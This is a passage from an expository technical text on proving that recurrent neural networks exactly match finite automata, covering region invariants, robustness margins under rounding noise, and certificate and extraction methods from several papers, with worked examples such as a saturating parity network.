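When the start, update and answer conditions all hold, the network and the DFA agree on every string. The start condition puts the initial hidden vector in the region of the DFA's initial state. If the hidden vector is in the region of the DFA's current state after some string, the update condition keeps it in the region of the DFA's new state after one more symbol. By induction, the hidden vector is in the region of the DFA's current state after every string, so the answer condition ensures that the network and the DFA give the same answer.

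The toy network with the update (h + x)/2, which accepts when h is at least 1/2, has an easy proof of this kind. The proof divides the values of h into two regions, [0, 1/2) and [1/2, 1). From either region, reading a 0 halves h, which puts it in the first region, and reading a 1 gives (h + 1)/2, which is in the second. The network therefore matches the two-state DFA for strings ending in 1.

This proof holds only in exact arithmetic. With the 32-bit rounding described earlier, a run of twenty-five 1s brings the hidden value to exactly 1, which lies outside both regions. A proof that holds under rounding needs a margin between the updated vectors and the edge of the region they must stay in.

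A saturating parity network has such a margin. It has one hidden number with h(0) = 1, accepts when h is positive, and computes

g(h, x) = tanh(w(1 − 2x)h).

A 0 keeps the sign of h and a 1 reverses it. For w = 2, let C(E) be all numbers of at least 0.44 and C(O) all numbers of at most −0.44. If h is at least 0.44, reading a 0 gives a new value of at least tanh(0.88) = 0.706, and reading a 1 gives at most −0.706. The same holds with the signs reversed for C(O), so all three conditions are met with a margin of 0.266. The network would still classify every string correctly if h were shifted by up to 0.26 after every symbol, and rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic shift it by less than a millionth.

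The margin depends on the weight w:

| Weight w | Size at which the hidden number settles | Largest error per symbol the network survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | none |
| 1.1 | 0.503 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.958 | 0.266 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.537 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.767 |

With w = 0.5, the network still recognises parity perfectly in exact arithmetic, with the positive and negative numbers as its regions. But the hidden number roughly halves with each symbol. In 32-bit floating point it reaches 0 after about 150 symbols, and the network rejects every longer string. Tests on strings of up to 100 symbols would not distinguish this network from the one with w = 2.

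### Why regions can be hard to find

If a network and a DFA are equivalent, suitable regions always exist. Let C(q) be the set of vectors that the network reaches after strings that lead the DFA to q. These sets meet all three conditions. Describing them in a form that a person or a program can check is difficult, and because equivalence is undecidable in general, no program can do it for every network.

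In *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tino, Horne and colleagues start from the largest possible region for each state, which contains every hidden vector from which the network gives the right outputs for that state on every input word. There are infinitely many words, and each may exclude more vectors, so the region's boundary can be extremely complicated.

A practical method is to look for a simpler shape, such as a box. For the parity network with w = 2, the box for E at first contains only the initial value 1. Each round applies the update to every box and enlarges the box of the next state to include the result. The lower end of E's box moves to 0.9640, 0.9586 and 0.9577, and never falls below 0.9575. Lowering that end to 0.95 finishes the proof, because tanh(1.9) is 0.956, which is still above 0.95.

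In a network with many units, a box also contains vectors that the network never reaches. If the update maps some of these outside the next box, the boxes grow and may eventually cross the boundary between accepting and rejecting. The proof attempt then fails even if the network and the DFA are equivalent.

Using more regions than the minimal DFA has states can help. Van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks had many separate clusters for the same parity, so one box around all the "even" clusters might also contain "odd" ones. A separate box for each cluster avoids this.

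### Contraction and saturation

An update contracts a region if it brings its vectors closer together. In the parity network with w = 2, an update near 0.9575 shrinks a small error to about a sixth of its size. If each update also adds a new error of at most e, the total error stays below about 1.2e, however long the string is.

If every symbol shrank the distance between any two hidden vectors by at least some fixed factor, the effect of early symbols would fade. The strings 0w and 1w have opposite parities, but they would lead to almost the same vector when w is long. The parity network avoids this because it shrinks distances near 0.9575 and −0.9575 but stretches them near 0, which keeps the two regions apart.

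Ginn and colleagues' training penalty encourages contraction everywhere. If the penalty fully succeeded, a network could recognise with a fixed margin only languages that depend on a fixed number of final symbols. In control engineering, the University of Stuttgart's *Guaranteeing Stability and Generalization in Neural Network Models for Dynamical Systems* similarly describes global stability as often too restrictive. It instead certifies that a trained recurrent network's state can't leave one region of its state space.

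Saturation makes it possible to build a network with a margin for any DFA. Omlin and Giles published such a construction in 1996, using second-order networks with sigmoid units. In a simplified version, each DFA state has one unit, which starts at 1 for the initial state and 0 for the others. On symbol a, the unit for state j adds up the values of all units whose states lead to j on a. If the sum is S, its new value is

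s(H(S − 1/2)), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

For the 103-state switch machine, at most two states lead to the same state on the same symbol. Let C(q) contain the vectors in which the unit for q is at least 0.95 and every other unit is between 0 and 0.05. If the current vector is in C(q) and H = 8, the unit for the next state receives a sum of at least 0.95, so its new value is at least 0.973. Every other unit receives at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.10, so its new value is at most 0.040. The new vector is therefore in the set C for the next state, and the same bounds apply after every symbol. The network matches the switch machine on every string, even if the program rounds each hidden value to two decimal places after every symbol.

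Bigger automata don't need very large weights. If up to d states lead to the same state on one symbol, H = 4 ln(4d − 1) is enough, which is about 33 for d = 1,000.

### What noise forces a network to do

These constructions show that a network can be organised like an automaton. According to Ginn and colleagues' summary, Mike Casey proved in 1996 that a recurrent network that robustly models a regular language must have a state space organised to correspond to the target automaton.

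Casey's networks operate with noise, which can represent rounding errors. According to Tino and colleagues, Casey proved that any loop in the automaton requires an attracting set in the network's state space, which draws in nearby vectors. In the parity automaton, a 0 leads from E back to E, and the network's hidden number approaches 0.9575 as the network reads 0s. Repeated 1s make the number alternate between values close to 0.9575 and −0.9575.

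Suppose a network with d tanh units is robust, meaning that it accepts the same strings even if each hidden value changes by up to ε after every symbol. For each string u, let R(u) be the set of hidden vectors the network might reach after reading u with such changes. If u and v are not interchangeable, R(u) and R(v) can't overlap, because from a shared vector the network would have to both accept and reject after the same extension.

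For every non-empty u, the set R(u) contains a cube with side length 2ε. These cubes all fit inside a cube with side length 2 + 2ε, so there are at most (1 + 1/ε)^d classes of non-empty strings, plus possibly one for the empty string. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the network's language is regular.

This also limits the number of DFA states. For eight units and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 214 million, compared with 3.4 × 10^38 from counting 16-bit patterns. But applying this limit requires a proof that the network is robust, which a finite set of noisy runs can't provide.

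By the same argument, Omlin and Giles's grid extraction is exact if no cell is wider than ε. Two reachable vectors in the same cell must then come from interchangeable strings, so either can represent the cell. Tino and colleagues report that Casey proved a similar result, that finitely many cells are always enough to separate the states. Kolen's objection therefore doesn't apply to robust networks. The doubling map isn't robust, because it doubles every small error.

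Similarly, Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that even small amounts of noise reduce analog networks to the power of finite automata. In 1999, Maass and Eduardo Sontag proved a stronger limit for Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size. Networks with such noise can reliably recognise only languages in which a fixed number of final symbols determines whether a string belongs.

Parity shows why unlimited noise is so damaging. Suppose that at each symbol there is a probability p that noise pushes the network into the wrong one of its two regions. After n symbols, the probability that it is in the right region is

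1/2 + (1 − 2p)^n / 2.

If p is one in a million, this is about 57% after a million symbols. Rounding errors are bounded, so they belong to the more favourable case.

Noise can also be useful in training. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) reports that networks trained with noise on several simple regular languages formed stable clusters corresponding to DFA states. Ordinary recurrent networks and LSTMs always lost accuracy as strings got longer, but the networks trained with noise did not. These results are experimental evidence of robustness, but they do not prove it for any particular network.

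### Bugaud's certificates

Recent work tries to find certificates for trained networks. In *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?*, Bugaud studies Elman networks with tanh units and uses a single region instead of one for each state. The region must be forward-invariant, meaning that no symbol leads out of it, and the classifier must accept everything in it with a positive margin. Bugaud proves that a network generalises to all lengths under this type of certificate if and only if such a region exists.

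Once the network enters the region, it accepts the string no matter which symbols follow. The language must therefore be an absorbing-state language, which Bugaud defines as one whose minimal DFA has an accepting state whose transitions all lead back to itself. The set of strings containing 11 is an example, because a string that contains 11 still contains it after more symbols are added.

Bugaud lists modular counting, languages that depend on the last k symbols, and alternating patterns as outside this class. So the class excludes parity and the language of strings ending in 1, although both have the short proofs above with one region per state. The theorem limits this type of certificate, not what can be proved about recurrent networks in general.

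By this definition, none of the seven Tomita languages belongs to the class. Five of them have a rejecting state that no symbol leads out of, such as the state reached after 000 in the fourth, but the definition requires an accepting one. Swapping "accept" and "reject" would put these five in the class.

Bugaud also says that the class is closed under intersection, but this is false under the definition as stated. Suppose one language contains the string 1 and every string that begins with 0, and another contains every string that begins with 1. The minimal DFA for each has an absorbing accepting state. Their intersection contains only the string 1, and its minimal DFA has no such state.

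Even for an absorbing-state language, a single accepting region is only part of a proof of exact equivalence. For the language of strings containing 11, one must also show that every such string leads the network into the region and that the network rejects all other strings. This requires regions for the other two states.

In Bugaud's experiments, a special training protocol succeeded in all 350 runs on 42 absorbing patterns, but in at most 7% of runs on 12 other patterns. Baseline training succeeded in 63% to 100% of runs on those 12 patterns, so the protocol caused most of the failures. The box method usually converged in about 14 rounds. A related method, which defines the region with a quadratic function, verified 109 of 110 networks with up to 70 hidden units.

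*Combining Theory and Benchmarks for Length Generalisation*, apparently a companion paper, calculates certificates from the weights. In a test on strings of a million symbols, all ten certified networks scored 100% after training on strings of about 15 symbols. Gated networks were much harder to certify. The method certified one of 20 GRUs and none of 20 LSTMs.

The companion paper also reports false positives, in which the method certified networks that had too few hidden units and did not generalise. A valid proof can't certify a wrong network, so an assumption must have failed, and the paper checks some of its preconditions only empirically. Both papers are probably workshop contributions, because the companion's title begins with the name of a workshop held in July 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

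Bugaud's theorem uses the exact tanh update. The positive margin leaves room for rounding errors, but a proof for the network as run on a computer would also need an upper bound on those errors.

### States that merge during training

van Rossem and Saxe offer an explanation of why ordinary training sometimes produces an automaton. They model what happens to two nearby hidden vectors, and predict that the squared distance between them after training is

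A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²).

B measures how much the correct outputs differ when the same continuations follow the two strings. If the outputs differ for some continuation in the training data, B is positive and the vectors stay a positive distance apart. If the outputs always agree, B is 0, and the vectors merge if A is negative. This happens when there is enough training data and the initial weights are small enough.

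In the experiment, 103,460 pairs of vectors merged, and the strings in every pair agreed on all later outputs. The theory also predicts that vectors for longer strings merge more easily, which helps explain why the extracted automata had redundant states for short strings before minimisation.

If the vectors merged completely and every symbol led from each remaining vector to one in the same finite set, each region could be a single point. Van Rossem and Saxe argue that the learned automaton must then be correct if the training data include all strings no longer than the number of states in the task's automaton. But that length doesn't guarantee correctness, because the learned automaton may have more states than the task needs. Parity needs two states, but the switch machine, also finite, agrees with parity on all strings of up to 50 symbols. The training strings have to reach every state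 of the learned automaton and test every transition between them.

The theory treats training as a continuous process and the network as an arbitrary smooth function, and it includes no noise. The extraction also merges vectors that are close but not identical, so a proof for one of the paper's trained networks would need to show that the update always sends vectors in the same cluster to a common cluster, even when the computer rounds the results.

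### Proofs about extracted controllers

*Differentiable Exact Learning* proves that the automata it extracts from its grid controllers are correct. The main type of controller multiplies its hidden vector by a matrix that depends on the symbol it reads, and chooses the write and move with the highest scores. It learns from recordings of a correct controller's actions, which don't reveal that controller's states.

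After training on numbers of at most three digits, some controllers correctly added pairs of 5,000-digit numbers. One such sum took 50,070,010 steps, all correct. But the paper constructs a wrong 14-state controller for binary addition that matches the correct 11-state one on every input of up to three digits and stops too early on some longer inputs. The grid has no size limit, and the paper proves that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient test length for every pair of controllers.

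The paper extracts automata in two ways. One method groups nearby hidden vectors, then merges groups until each symbol leads to only one next state. If merging produces a contradiction, the method halves the distance within which vectors count as close and starts again. The other method applies to controllers whose matrices contain probabilities. Further training pushes one probability in each set towards 1 and the rest towards 0, and the program then keeps only the largest.

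The paper gives eight correctness proofs, five for automata extracted by grouping and three for automata extracted by the probability method. They cover binary and decimal addition and multiplication for numbers of any length, and a controller that simulates any Turing machine with a binary alphabet. Each proof matches the extracted states and grid contents to stages of the known algorithm, and shows that every step preserves the match. Programs check the finite list of transitions, and induction extends the result to inputs of every length. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, generated the proofs, and the authors checked them.

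These are proofs about the discrete automata. To apply them to the networks, the paper makes a different assumption for each extraction method:

- For grouping, every further run of the network must leave the extracted graph unchanged. In one example, the graph stopped changing after 23 sampled runs, which is finite evidence for a claim about all runs.
- For the probability method, the hidden vector must always stay within a distance ε of the vector that has a 1 for the intended state and 0 elsewhere. Let μ be the smallest lead of the correct action's score over any other action's, and ρ the largest rounding error in a score. If μ is greater than ε + 2ρ, the network always chooses the correct action.

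The second assumption uses regions as the proof at the start of this section does. Here C(q) contains all vectors within ε of the ideal vector for q. The inequality proves that the actions are right inside these regions, but the paper assumes that the network's state never leaves them.

A parity controller shows that this assumption can fail. Suppose each update puts a share 1 − p of a state's probability on the correct next state and p on the other. The share on the correct state after n symbols then follows the formula given above for random noise. With p = 10^−7, it falls to about 57% after ten million symbols. Unlike the tanh network, this controller doesn't pull the hidden vector back, so the correct state's lead over the other shrinks towards zero for any positive p, even in exact arithmetic.

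The size of p matters in practice. In the paper's experiments, longer training with a stronger penalty reduced the unwanted probabilities to the smallest positive numbers the storage format allows, about 10^−45 for 32-bit numbers. At that size, the drift would be negligible over any run a computer could finish.

### Networks built to be read

The drift disappears if the matrices contain only exact 0s and 1s. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) describes how to turn any DFA into such a linear network. The hidden vector has one entry per state, which is 1 for the current state and 0 for the others. The matrix for symbol a has a 1 in row q′, column q if a leads from q to q′. For parity, the matrix for 0 leaves the vector unchanged and the matrix for 1 swaps its two entries.

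Anyone can read the DFA's transition table directly from these matrices. Each region is a single point, and computers multiply and add these 0s and 1s without rounding, so the match is exact in any ordinary number format. However, the paper warns that some of the matrices can have a norm greater than 1, so they can lengthen some vectors. This can make a recurrence unstable, and the paper says that language models never use such matrices.

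*Logic-Gated Time-Shared Feedforward Networks for Alternating Finite Automata* (Dhayalkar, 2026) uses threshold units with connection weights of 0 or 1. A unit turns on if the number of active inputs is greater than its bias. With a bias of 0.5, one active input is enough, so the unit computes a logical OR. With d inputs and a bias of d − 0.5, all the inputs must be active, so it computes an AND. The number of active inputs is a whole number and therefore at least 0.5 away from the bias, so small rounding errors can't change the result.

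The connections and the type of each unit are visible in the parameters. Dhayalkar also trains a continuous version of the network on labelled strings and reports that this version recovered the original automata perfectly in controlled experiments.

The paper claims that n such units can exactly simulate any alternating automaton with n states, but this can't be true if the network reads a string from left to right. In an alternating automaton, some states accept if at least one of the possible next states accepts, and others only if all of them do. Some of these automata with n states need a DFA with 2^(2^n) states. A left-to-right network of n units that are either on or off is a DFA with at most 2^n states, one for each combination of units.
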